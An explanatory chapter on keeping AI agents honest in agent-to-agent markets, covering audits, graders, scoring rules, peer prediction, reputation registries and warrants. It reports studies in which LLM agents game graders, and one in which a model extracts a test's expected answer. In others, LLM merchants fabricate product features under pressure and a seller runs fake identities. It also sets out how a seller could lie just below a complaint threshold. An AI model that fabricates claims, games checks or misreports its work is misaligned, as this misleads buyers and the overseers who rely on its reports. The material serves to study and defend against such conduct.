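*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulates a market in which the payer judges the work. The market had 25 agents running on five inexpensive models, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. In each round, every agent received two tasks, such as editing a document or querying a database, and had to hire another agent to do them. Interested agents submitted a price and a proposal. The winner did the work at its own expense, and the payer then inspected it and chose to pay between 50 and 100 per cent of the agreed price. Automated tests also scored the work, but the payer could not see the scores. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and added a copy of the richest.

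Agents that traded ended with $166 on average, compared with $50.50 for agents that did their own tasks, but this comparison may overstate the benefit of trade. Agents working alone earned each task's reward multiplied by their test score, which averaged 0.46. The market's published profit formula gives the hiring agent the full reward, however bad the work. If the simulation followed that formula, this difference alone could roughly double the income from trade. A fairer measure is the value of the finished work, adjusted for quality, minus the computing cost. By that measure, a completed task was worth 1.58 times as much in the market as when agents worked alone.

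About 42 per cent of transactions ended in what Liu and colleagues call a dispute, meaning that the payer paid less than 95 per cent of the price. The contractor could not appeal. In the three runs they analysed most closely, 1,161 of 1,957 jobs were adequate, meaning they scored at least half marks. Payers disputed 14 per cent of these adequate jobs, and Liu and colleagues call these disputes false. These figures imply that about four in five disputes concerned failed work, and that about one in six failed jobs still earned at least 95 per cent of the price.

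Payers in this market save money by calling good work bad, but their false disputes seem to have come at least as much from poor judgement as from opportunism. An agent that cared only about the current deal would always pay 50 per cent, yet perfect work earned 98 per cent of the price on average, and complete failures earned 59 per cent. False disputes were no more common on expensive jobs, where they would have saved the payer more. Payers disputed only 5 per cent of excellent work but struggled to judge work of middling quality. The rate of false disputes also varied by model, from 2 per cent for GPT agents to almost 17 per cent for GLM 4.7 Flash agents. Payers may also have held back to protect their reputations, because other agents could see what they had paid before.

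Instructing agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce underpayment over ten runs per experiment. An honest payer may mark down mediocre work that an indifferent one would accept, so a dispute isn't necessarily a sign of cheating.

Other changes to the market had clearer effects. When agents could see which model each counterparty ran on, they traded mostly with agents that ran on their own model, and neither quality nor wealth improved. Replacing three agents every three rounds, instead of one every six, lowered both quality and wealth.

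The guaranteed half payment protects contractors, but it also weakens their reason to do good work. In the data-cleaning example, the agreed price is $800, careful work costs $600 and a quick pass costs $100. If the retailer paid as Diagon's agents did on average, the supplier would receive $784 for careful work and $474 for failed work. Careful work would bring in $310 more but cost $500 more, so the supplier would choose the quick pass. Suppliers will also charge for the risk of an unfair verdict. A supplier that expects to receive only half the price on 14 per cent of its good jobs must bid at least $645 to cover a cost of $600.

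### How many audits are enough?

An independent auditor can check a random sample of reports instead of all of them. Earlier, lying about a result stopped being profitable once the detection probability d exceeded b/(b + L), where b is the fee and L the penalty. If the payer audits a share q of reported successes, and an audit exposes a false report with probability a, then d = qa. Deterring lies therefore requires

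q > b / [a(b + L)].

The support vendor earns $1 per resolved case. If an audit costs $2 and never misses a false claim, checking all of 1,000 claims would cost $2,000, twice the fees at stake. The table shows the number of audits at which lying breaks even, so the payer needs slightly more to make lying unprofitable. The last column assumes that audits wrongly reject 1 per cent of the true claims they examine.

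| Penalty per false claim | Audits per 1,000 claims | Cost of audits | Average loss to an honest vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 200 | $400 | $10 |
| $19 | 50 | $100 | $10 |
| $99 | 10 | $20 | $10 |

Higher penalties save the payer money without raising an honest vendor's average loss, because each wrong finding costs more but happens less often. However, the vendor's risk grows. With a $4 penalty, an honest vendor can expect two wrong findings that cost it $5 each, while with a $99 penalty it usually loses nothing but occasionally loses $100. If audits miss a quarter of false claims, the payer can compensate by running a third more audits.

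Economists call this arrangement costly verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a business owner who knows how well a project has done and an investor who can find out only through an expensive audit. If audits must follow a fixed rule, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The owner pays a fixed sum, and the investor audits only if the owner reports a result too poor to cover it, because the owner could save money by falsely reporting a poor result. By the same reasoning, the payer in an agent market should audit claimed successes, which the agent is paid for, and not admitted failures.

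Townsend then showed that random audits can do better than this fixed rule. Suppose the owner owes $100 after a good year and $40 after a bad one, and a good year brings in $200. An owner who falsely reports a bad year saves $60. If an audit exposes the lie, the contract lets the investor take the whole $200, which costs the owner $100 more than honesty. Ignoring the cost of the audit, lying loses the owner money on average if the chance of an audit is above 60/160, or 37.5 per cent. The investor can therefore skip almost five in eight of the audits the fixed rule requires. With severe enough penalties, the necessary chance of an audit gets close to zero, though it can't reach it.

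In Townsend's model, audits reveal the truth without error, and both sides trust the device that decides when to audit. Real payers, however, have a reason to abandon the plan. Once the threat of an audit deters lying, every audit confirms an honest report, and a payer who looks only at the latest results will think the audits waste money. A supplier that expects the audits to stop will start lying again. The contract should therefore fix the audit rate in advance, and neither side should be able to choose or predict which cases are audited.

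The auditor also needs an incentive to check properly. An auditor hired by the supplier can win repeat business by approving everything, and one that earns a bonus for each fault will report too many. Hiring someone to check the auditor creates the same problem with the checker, as Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser pointed out about people who rate products.

A simple precaution is to pay the judge the same amount whoever loses. Li, Martin and Zhang proposed an arbitrator for markets in computing power and data storage in *Design of a Multiagent-based E-Marketplace to Secure Service Trading on the Internet*. If the supplier is at fault, it pays a penalty and the customer pays nothing. If the customer is at fault, it pays the supplier the price and also pays the same penalty. The marketplace operator keeps one penalty in both cases, so it has no reason to favour either side.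 But it also collects a service fee from each party when a deal goes smoothly, so it would earn more from a dispute than from a smooth deal if the penalty exceeded the two fees combined.

Some accusations can't be checked against evidence, such as a customer's claim that the supplier never replied. Li and colleagues propose that the two agents repeat the exchange through the arbitrator, which can then see who fails to respond. This works for a file that takes almost no effort to resend, but not for a credence good, because the proposal assumes that a third party can easily recognise a breach.

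### Automated graders

An automated grader can check every job at little cost. It may be a fixed program, such as a set of software tests, or a language model that judges the work. The grader has no stake in the result, but the party that chooses and configures it usually does, like the support vendors that count their own resolved cases.

An unbiased grader can still make skimping profitable through its mistakes. Suppose it passes careful work with probability g and skimped work with probability s, and the supplier receives the fee b only for a pass. Careful work is worth the extra cost c only if

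(g − s)b > c.

In the data-cleaning deal, b is $800 and c is $500, so the pass rates for careful and skimped work must differ by more than 62.5 percentage points. A grader that passes 90 per cent of careful work must pass fewer than 27.5 per cent of skimped work. The payers in Diagon were language models judging other models' work. Counting a full payment as a pass and anything less as a fail, they passed about 86 per cent of adequate jobs and 17 per cent of failed ones, a gap of 69 points. That gap would be just large enough for the data-cleaning deal, but only if suppliers did not learn to make bad work look good.

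Suppliers who are paid when a grader approves their agent's work have a strong incentive to learn how to get that approval. The agent can discover which styles of answer win approval or which parts of the work are never checked. If the grader also reads the supplier's explanation of the work, the supplier can include confident claims or text meant to steer the verdict. Fixed tests can also be exploited when the agent has access to them, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the expected answer to a task.

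The risk grows when the supplier's model is much stronger than the grader. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) compared ways to evaluate language models that give deceptive answers. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. A buyer that saves money by using a small grader may therefore reward deceptive answers. The buyer could have people audit a random sample of the grader's verdicts to see how often it passes bad work, and so estimate s in the formula above.

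### Forecasts that somebody later checks

Sometimes the payer learns the truth only after having to act. The retailer might ask an agent how likely a cleaned file is to pass a full inspection next month. Under a proper scoring rule, the agent's expected payment for such a forecast is highest when it reports the probability it believes.

A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast r and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the file passes and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. Suppose the agent believes the chance of a pass is 70 per cent, and the retailer pays it $100 minus $100 times its score.

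| Forecast | Score if the file passes | Score if it fails | Average score | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | $75 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | $79 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | $75 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | $70 |

If p is the probability that the agent believes, its expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent controls only the term (r − p)², which is smallest when its forecast r equals p. Squaring the error is essential because the agent would exaggerate if the retailer used the plain difference. If p were 70 per cent, for example, a forecast of 70 per cent would have an average error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100 per cent would have an average error of only 0.30.

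The rule only weakly discourages small lies. Raising the forecast from 70 to 90 per cent costs the agent $4 on average. If the higher figure wins a contract worth $200 in profit, the retailer would have to stake more than $5,000 on the score to deter the lie. The forecaster should also have no control over the outcome, because a supplier that predicts certain failure and then ruins the file earns a perfect score.

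### Reports that nobody ever checks

If nobody will ever learn whether the outcome was delivered, the payer can compare reports with one another. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction, which pays each reporter according to how well its report predicts another reporter's.

Suppose the retailer hires two agents to inspect separate samples of a cleaned file that is equally likely to be good or poor. The probabilities come from an example by Miller and colleagues. An inspector finds its sample clean 85 per cent of the time if the file is good and 45 per cent of the time if it is poor, so 65 per cent of samples look clean overall. An inspector that finds its sample clean should expect a 71 per cent chance that the other inspector does too. If it finds errors, it should expect a 54 per cent chance that the other finds its sample clean.

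Paying the inspectors simply for agreeing would discourage them from reporting errors. An inspector that finds errors has a 54 per cent chance of matching the other's report if it lies and says the sample is clean, but only a 46 per cent chance if it reports the errors.

Peer prediction instead turns each report into a forecast. If an inspector reports "clean", the operator records a 71 per cent chance that the other inspector will report "clean". If the inspector reports "errors", the operator records a 54 per cent chance that the other will report "clean". The operator then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. If the second inspector is honest, the average payments under the Brier rule used above are as follows.

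| What the inspector found | Pay for reporting "clean" | Pay for reporting "errors" |
|---|---|---|
| A clean sample | $79.47 | $76.38 |
| Errors | $72.04 | $75.13 |

Honesty is the better choice in both rows. The inspector doesn't have to calculate any probabilities, but it must trust the operator to calculate them correctly. If both report honestly, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, which game theory calls a Nash equilibrium. An early version by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) funded each payment by charging someone other than the reporter whose answer the payee had to predict.

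Honest reporting is one equilibrium, but so is both inspectors always reporting "clean" without opening the file. In that case each earns $91.68, and one that switched to "errors" would earn $78.44, so neither has a reason to switch. Honest inspectors average only $77.95 and also have to do the work. Two agents could reach the dishonest equilibrium without a secret agreement if each had learned which report earns more.

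Later designs remove the reward for such empty agreement. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed comparing reports across several tasks. An inspector is rewarded when its report matches another's on the same task and penalised when it matches the other's report on a different task. With the probabilities above, honest inspectors agree on the same file 62.5 per cent of the time and on unrelated files 54.5 per cent of the time. If the reward and the penalty are each $100, an honest inspector earns $8 on average. Inspectors that always report "clean" match in both comparisons, so the reward and penalty cancel and they earn nothing.

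However, inspectors could still base their reports on something that varies between files but has little to do with quality, such as whether the first page looks tidy. Their reports would agree more often on the same file than on different files, so they would collect the reward without checking the quality of the work.

Qiu and colleagues adapted a related method to language models. One model's answer serves as a clue, and another model, called the expert, predicts a third model's answer with and without it. The score is

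log P(third model's answer, given the clue) − log P(third model's answer).

In the inspection example, one inspector's report of "clean" raises the predicted chance that the other will report "clean" from 65 to 71 per cent, which earns a positive score if the other does. If everyone always answered "clean", the prediction would be 100 per cent with or without the first report, and the score would be zero. Under this rule, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any participant more. The proof assumes that all participants share the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for participants with different beliefs, if the groups of reporters and experts are large and varied.

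Their experiments used questions from 85 subjects and models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly indicates a model's size. In one test, they retrained an 8-billion-parameter model, which earlier training had made less truthful, on answers ranked by peer prediction. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction also resisted deception better as the gap between the expert and the models under test grew, and it still worked when those models were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

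That makes peer prediction a promising alternative to a small automated grader, but the experiments did not involve a market. The researchers could check the models' accuracy against known answers, and the deceptive models were not firms' agents competing for contracts. Peer prediction also rewards reporters for reporting what they believe, which may be wrong. If every inspector runs on the same model and overlooks the same fault, all of them can honestly approve a bad file.

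It is also harder to get honest reports from customers when a seller chooses when to cheat. Jurca and Faltings, in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Binary Reputation Mechanisms*, considered an online weather service that sometimes breaks down. After a successful delivery, the next succeeds with a probability of 95 per cent, while after a failure, the next fails with a probability of 70 per cent. Each customer's experience therefore helps predict the next customer's, and customers earn more by reporting honestly if they are paid only when their report matches the next one. This no longer works if the seller usually delivers and occasionally cheats. A cheated customer expects the seller to serve the next one properly, and so earns more by reporting success.

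For such sellers, Jurca and Faltings describe a system in which both sides report, using the example of a hotel and its guest. If the hotel claims to have provided the promised service and the guest denies it, the operator cannot tell which of them is lying, so it fines both and records a negative report against the hotel. An honest guest accepts the fine because a reputation for truthful complaints discourages the hotel from cheating on later visits. In their example, the guest has a 70 per cent chance of returning after each stay, and the fines are 20 for the hotel and 1 for the guest. A guest who will never return has no such reason to pay the fine and would do better to let the hotel's false claim stand.

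## Can ratings and reputation keep agents honest?

Ratings can keep an agent honest if it expects to lose more in future sales than it gains from a lie. This requires that ratings be accurate and arrive in time, and that the agent can't easily replace its name. An open registry with more than 170,000 agents fell well short of these conditions in early 2026.

### What future sales are worth

In the data-cleaning example, careful work at a price of $800 earns the supplier $200 and a quick pass earns $700, so cheating gains it $500. Suppose the retailer always discovers the cheating and no customer ever hires the supplier again. Let g be the gain from cheating once, π the honest profit on each job, and δ the discount factor, the value today of a dollar expected from the next job. The discount factor is below 1 because later money is worth less and because the next job may never come. The supplier's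 future business is then worth

δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ).

Honesty is the better strategy if this is at least g, which means

δ ≥ g/(g + π).

Here g is $500 and π is $200, so δ must be at least 0.71 for the supplier to work carefully. Future business is worth $1,800 when δ is 0.9 but only $200 when δ is 0.5, so in the second case the supplier cheats. If customers discover cheating only some of the time, the supplier's expected loss from cheating shrinks in proportion. With δ at 0.9, customers must catch at least 28 per cent of bad jobs to deter cheating.

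Reputation can keep agents honest even when their customers change each time. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models strangers who meet at random on the internet and can see each other's records. A fixed share of them leaves after each round, so the chance of staying acts as the discount factor. With the paper's payoffs, everyone can cooperate as long as at least half the players stay after each round and nobody can change names.

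A seller that knows a job is its last has no later sales to lose by cheating, and some sellers plan to cheat at the end for that reason. Friedman and Resnick mention a partial remedy studied by the economist Steven Tadelis, which is to let sellers sell their names when they leave, so that they have a reason to protect those names until then.

Late ratings weaken the deterrent too. If the supplier can cheat on k jobs before the first bad rating appears, the condition becomes

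δᵏ ≥ g/(g + π).

With δ at 0.9, honesty is still more profitable if the supplier can cheat on three jobs before a customer notices (0.9³ = 0.73), but not if it can cheat on four (0.9⁴ = 0.66). A software agent that takes many jobs at once could cheat on four or more before the first customer opens the delivered file.

### False ratings

Ratings deter cheating only if raters tell the truth. Zhang and Cohen's *Design of a Mechanism for Promoting Honesty in E-Marketplaces* distinguishes "ballot stuffing" (unfair praise to promote a seller) from "bad-mouthing" (unfair criticism to drive a seller out).

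Jurca and Faltings pointed out in *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism* that even an agent that isn't working for a seller can have reasons to misreport. Honest praise helps competitors find a good supplier and makes that supplier harder to book. A false complaint has the opposite effect and also makes the complainer's record look better by comparison.

One early approach was to pay for truthful ratings through brokers. An agent buys a possible partner's record from a broker before a deal and can sell the broker a report afterwards. As in the earlier weather-service example, the broker pays for a report only if it matches the next one. Suppose that a seller who has just delivered or cheated does the same in its next deal 80 per cent of the time, and that 20 per cent of all reports are false. An honest report then matches the next one 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2),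 and a false report 32 per cent. Honesty loses this advantage once half of all reports are false. Agents pay brokers in a separate currency that they can earn only by selling reports, so persistent liars run out of it and lose access to the records.

Like other payments for matching reports, the scheme fails if a seller cheats only occasionally or if raters collude. Zhang and Cohen proposed that sellers reward honest raters instead. In their design, sellers offer better terms to buyers whose ratings many others rely on, because those buyers' approval brings in customers. In a simulation with 100 buyers and 10 sellers, honest raters gained more than dishonest ones, but the difference over 20 days was fairly small.

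### Starting again under a new name

A bad rating does little harm to a seller who can abandon the name it is attached to. If customers treat a new supplier as well as an established one, the data company can do a quick pass for $700, change its name and start again without risking future sales.

To prevent this, a new name has to be expensive. If the supplier must pay F for its next name, the cost today is δF, which must be at least $500. If δ is 0.9, F must be at least about $556. The supplier could pay this as a fee or by accepting low prices until it has a record. But an honest newcomer would have to pay it too, and a small firm that expects only $400 in total profit from two jobs would stay out.

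Friedman and Resnick called the informal version of an entry fee "paying your dues". Newcomers accept poor treatment from established players. For example, an eBay seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. They proved that if names are free and people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement in a large population produces substantially more cooperation than this. In their model, full cooperation gives each player 1 per round, and paying dues reduces the average to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. If a tenth leave, the loss is about 5 per cent. An explicit entry fee avoids the mistreatment, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can exclude poor honest users.

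A good reputation can also increase the temptation to cheat, because customers entrust more to an agent that has one. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can either earn a fee on the business it handles or take part of the money and restart. Leaving aside the cost of doing good work, its immediate gain from taking the money is

(θ − f)v − κ,

where v is the value of the business, θ the share the agent can take, f its fee rate and κ the cost of re-establishing itself. Suppose it can take 60 per cent, its fee is 5 per cent and a restart costs $1,000. An agent handling $1,000 would lose $450 by absconding, while one handling $10,000 would gain $4,500. The larger agent also has more future fees to lose, so whether it stays honest depends on how quickly it can rebuild its business.

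### A penalty based on complaints

A marketplace operator usually cannot check sellers' claims, but it can count complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a rating that uses only the complaint rate. They built simulated markets from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. An AI merchant wrote its listing after seeing some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings. A correct guess about a feature it had not seen did not count as a fabrication.

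The merchants ran on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their instructions required them to list only features the product had, but also put them under competitive pressure. By the paper's definition, they fabricated 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added, although the abstract refers to a majority of listings.

One version of the competitive-pressure instructions told the merchant that beating competitors was its only objective, and the other told it to ignore generic disclaimers. The merchants therefore had conflicting orders, and they often followed the order to sell. The experiment does not show how often these models would lie without such pressure.

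Rewording the request for honesty made little difference. Across six wordings, the fabrication rate ranged from 43 to 93 per cent when winning was the only objective. A warning about complaints and lost reputation reduced the rate to 48 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and 43 per cent for Gemini, but it stayed at 81 per cent for Gemma and 72 per cent for Llama.

Buyers rewarded the fabrications. Yang and colleagues had the same four models choose between an honest listing and one padded with invented features. Gemma chose the padded listing 80 per cent of the time when it had one invented feature, and at least 90 per cent when it had several. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini chose it at least 95 per cent of the time, and Llama almost always did. The buyers had no way to verify a claim, but they could have given less weight to the longer list.

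In the proposed system, each merchant has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which it sees as a rating of up to five stars. The reputation recovers a little each round and falls by

c(1 + λr) max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, τ is the rate that the operator forgives as noise, c sets the overall severity and λ sets how much more severely the operator punishes trusted sellers.

Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so even an honest seller receives complaints. A flat penalty of cD would keep its rating permanently below the maximum. The operator can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints and set the threshold τ slightly higher. This works only if there are enough nearly honest sellers to estimate that rate. It also doesn't protect an honest seller from a competitor that organises enough false complaints to push it over the threshold.

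Trusted sellers face a higher penalty because buyers examine their claims less closely. The same lie produces fewer complaints, so a flat penalty would be weakest for the sellers who reach the most customers. The operator cannot measure from complaints how quickly scrutiny falls as reputation rises, so Yang and colleagues assumed a rate and obtained a λ of about 3.6. Suppose c is 1, τ is 7.5 per cent and two sellers each have a complaint rate of 12.5 per cent. A seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.23 (4.6 × 0.05), or more than a star, while one with a reputation of 0.25 loses 0.095 (1.9 × 0.05), or about half a star.

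Honest sellers kept 100 per cent of their sales under the new penalty, compared with 91 per cent under a strong flat penalty. They kept 89 per cent when the researchers removed the threshold but still punished trusted sellers more. Three established methods of scoring sellers or detecting changes in complaints each preserved 96 per cent. The new penalty also produced the lowest total of misled buyers and sales lost by honest sellers, whichever of the four models ran the merchants.

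However, the penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. It protected buyers by reducing low-rated merchants' sales. Merchants fabricated much less only after the researchers added a reflection note. When a merchant's rating fell, the note told it that its last change was hurting its sales and that it should reverse the change.

If the note disappeared once the rating recovered, the merchants began fabricating again. A note that stayed for the rest of the simulation reduced fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two openly available models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the two commercial models. A neutral note of similar length, sent at the same times, had almost no effect.

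Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because the note does not mention honesty and merchants saw it only after they had lost sales by lying. Explaining the penalty in the original prompt was much less effective and left fabrication near 50 per cent. But the note also contains an instruction, so the merchant may simply have obeyed it. Sending the same note to merchants that faced no penalty would help distinguish the two explanations. In a real market, the operator could send the note with each seller's sales figures, but a dishonest firm could remove it before its agent saw it.

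### The lie that stays under the threshold

A seller can also lie just little enough to stay within the forgiven complaint rate. Let p be the share of satisfied buyers who complain, q the share of misled buyers who complain, and m the margin that the operator adds, so that τ = (1 + m)p. In the worst case that Yang and colleagues consider, a seller whose claims are false at a rate f misleads the same share of buyers. Its complaint rate is qf + p(1 − f), which reaches τ when

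f = mp/(q − p).

Suppose 4 per cent of satisfied buyers complain, and the operator tolerates a complaint rate one and a half times that, or 6 per cent. How often the seller can lie without penalty then depends on what share of misled buyers complain.

| Misled buyers who complain | False claims the seller can make without a penalty |
|---|---|
| 44% | 5% |
| 14% | 20% |
| 6% | 100% |

The last row is close to a credence good. A buyer who cannot tell whether cotton is organic will rarely complain that it isn't, so the penalty is least effective where false claims are hardest to detect.

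The four models were bad at exploiting the threshold. When Yang and colleagues explained the loophole without revealing the exact threshold, the merchants overshot it, fabricated 47 to 77 per cent of their added features and lost their reputations. They still misled 24 to 35 per cent of buyers, compared with 2.3 per cent for a seller that calculated its lies exactly. More capable models might calculate more accurately, protecting the seller's rating while misleading fewer buyers.

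### One seller behind many names

Each merchant in Yang and colleagues' market had one name, but *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) studied a dishonest seller that used several. Twelve seller accounts offered used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds, and the dishonest seller controlled none, three, six or nine of the accounts. All its cars were in poor condition, but it advertised them as better and wrote in a different style for each account.

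Buyers voted on each purchase, and an account's rating was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When a false identity's rating fell below 0.3, the dishonest seller abandoned it and opened a new one with a rating of 0.8. A new identity therefore had a higher rating than an established seller with seven positive votes out of ten, which gave newcomers an advantage instead of making them earn trust first.

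All the sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, while the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 in separate tests. With three false identities, the dishonest seller earned less than 5 per cent of the market's revenue. With nine, it held three-quarters of the accounts but earned only 10 to 17 per cent, depending on the buyers' model, so the buyers avoided most of its offers. Honest sellers lost some business to the fraud, and they lost more because suspicious buyers bought less from everyone. The number of bids fell from about ten a round to six.

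The ratings contained useful information that the buyers did not use consistently. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the false identities' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues tried a defence called the Skeptical Guardian. It is a set of instructions to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed quality, and to check the description against the seller's rating and the buyer's past purchases. With six false identities and Gemini buyers, it cut the dishonest seller's share of revenue by about 30 per cent. The buyers' large average losses shrank almost to zero, and the volume of trade stayed about the same.

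Training a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a buyer raised its detection rate for false identities from 88 to 92 per cent, even as their number rose from three to about seven. Its purchase rate with false identities was still 11 per cent. It was also cautious with honest sellers, and its purchase rate with them varied between 17 and 33 per cent during training. The trained model ranked first of 20 on the paper's overall score, but that score also includes a separate simulation of price wars.

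These results come from three runs per setting, under conditions that favoured ratings. Buyers learned a car's true quality as soon as they bought it, and only buyers could vote. The false identities never praised one another, which they could do in a market where anyone can leave a rating.

### Agent registries and verified identities

A registry can give each agent a lasting name to which customers attach ratings. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for such registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, and its contracts have been running on Ethereum since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) describes the standard's three parts, which record agents' identities, customers' feedback and independent checks of agents' work.

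Xiong, Li and colleagues examined the identity and feedback registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found no working registry of independent checks (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026).

| Blockchain | Registered agents | Agents with a valid file and a live service | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
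| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents were placeholders, and about 99 per cent or more of the feedback on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. This suggests coordination but does not prove it, since unrelated people may also use the same source.

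The standard stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can post a false rating from another account. On Base, a rating cost about a quarter of a cent, and one top rating was enough to raise the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. The median agent there had received $0.70 in payments, which was 259 times the cost of the false rating.

The designers of ERC-8004 expect other services to select trustworthy reviewers so that buyers don't have to rely on the raw average. But Xiong and colleagues found that the planned system for rating the reviewers did not yet exist. An agent's identity can also be transferred, so a dishonest seller could buy one with a good record.

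Payment records may be harder to fake than reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 66 million agent transactions, worth $6.1 million, to rate each provider by the chains of payments that connect it to businesses a buyer already trusts. One of its methods limits the rating to the amount that can flow along those chains. If trusted businesses have paid a group of accounts $50 in total, the limit stays at $50 even if the group opens another thousand accounts and pays itself millions.

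In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulation cost the buyers about 20 per cent of their total spending. Ramji and colleagues estimate that their own ratings were about 23 times harder to manipulate than a standard method based on similarities between buyers. But cheated customers pay too, so a payment doesn't show that the seller was honest. A good score also doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose, as *AgentValve* notes, so the buyer still needs a spending limit.

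Verified identities address false names more directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying each agent to a verified principal, so that a rating system can disregard many endorsements from the same party. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity also include its software version, its authority to spend, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. The software version matters because a rating earned with one model may be a poor guide to how its replacement will behave.

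By late 2026, payment networks and shops had introduced or announced their own identity schemes, such as Mastercard's verification and Walmart's agent profiles, alongside the open registries. Verification makes it harder for an excluded agent to return under a new name. But knowing who is behind an agent does not show whether its work was good, so a market still needs honest ratings or some other check.

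Verification also has drawbacks. It takes time and paperwork, which burden a small developer more than a large company. A public link between an agent and its principal could let competitors see what a firm buys and from whom. Friedman and Resnick gave stronger reasons for anonymity, such as protecting people who seek support for a stigmatised illness.

Their compromise was a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, a single lasting pseudonym for each person in a given market. An intermediary verifies the applicant and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, much as a signature on a sealed envelope can pass through carbon paper to the letter inside. It knows who has received a pseudonym but not which one, and it refuses to issue anyone a second. Applicants should wait a random time before using their pseudonyms, because the intermediary could otherwise match a new name in the market to its latest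 applicant. The guarantee is weaker for firms, because an owner who can cheaply set up another company can apply again.

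## Do deposits and warrants work where ratings fail?

Deposits can deter some lies that ratings cannot, but only if somebody can prove that a claim was false. A seller can escape a bad rating by changing its name, and on its last job it has no reason to protect its rating. In both cases, it can still lose a deposit it has already paid.

### How a warrant works

A warrant is a deposit that a seller stakes on a specific claim. A third party holds the stake in escrow until the deal is over, and a label on the offer shows which claim the seller has backed. A buyer who later believes the claim is false can pay a small fee to challenge it, and a judge then compares the product with the claim. The buyer receives the stake if the claim was false. Otherwise, the buyer loses the fee and the seller gets the stake back.

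*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests this arrangement in a simulated market, TruthMarketTwin. A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality product costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The stake on a high-quality claim is $8 and a challenge costs $1.

| What the seller does | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
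|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as low | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high and keeps the stake | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells low quality as high and loses the stake | −$2 | $3 |

If q is the chance that a buyer successfully challenges a false claim, a false claim backed by a warrant earns the seller 6 − 8q dollars on average. That is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale once q exceeds 1/4, and it is a loss once q exceeds 3/4. A seller that can make only low-quality products earns just $1 by being honest, so q must exceed 5/8 to deter it from lying.

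These thresholds compare one honest sale with one dishonest sale. In the simulation, each seller can spend $18 a round on production, enough to make four high-quality products or nine low-quality ones. Four honest sales earn $16, while selling nine low-quality products under false warrants earns 9(6 − 8q) dollars. If stakes don't come out of the same $18, a seller that can sell everything it makes therefore earns more from honesty only when q exceeds about 53 per cent.

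A successful challenge earns the buyer $7 after the fee, so challenging a claim is worthwhile even if the buyer thinks the chance that it is false is only slightly above one in eight.

A warrant can separate honest sellers from dishonest ones because a dishonest seller expects to lose the money it puts up, while an honest one only gives up the use of it temporarily. The penalty also doesn't depend on future sales, so it is as strong in the last round as in the first.

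### Why buyers must distrust unwarranted claims

If warrants are voluntary, a dishonest seller can decline to offer one and earn $6 from a lie with no stake at risk. Warrants don't deter lying as long as buyers pay the same price for unwarranted claims.

If buyers assume that any claim of high quality made without a warrant is false, they expect to lose $4 by believing it, so they don't buy. A liar without a warrant sells nothing and loses the $2 it spent on production. An honest seller would also sell nothing without a warrant, so it offers one. The only claims still made without a warrant are false, which confirms the buyers' assumption. Lei and colleagues show that this is a Nash equilibrium.

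Mild suspicion isn't enough to make a buyer reject a claim that has no warrant. If the buyer has no better offer and thinks the claim is more likely true than false, it expects to gain by accepting. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the AI buyers that preferred listings padded with invented features were even less suspicious.

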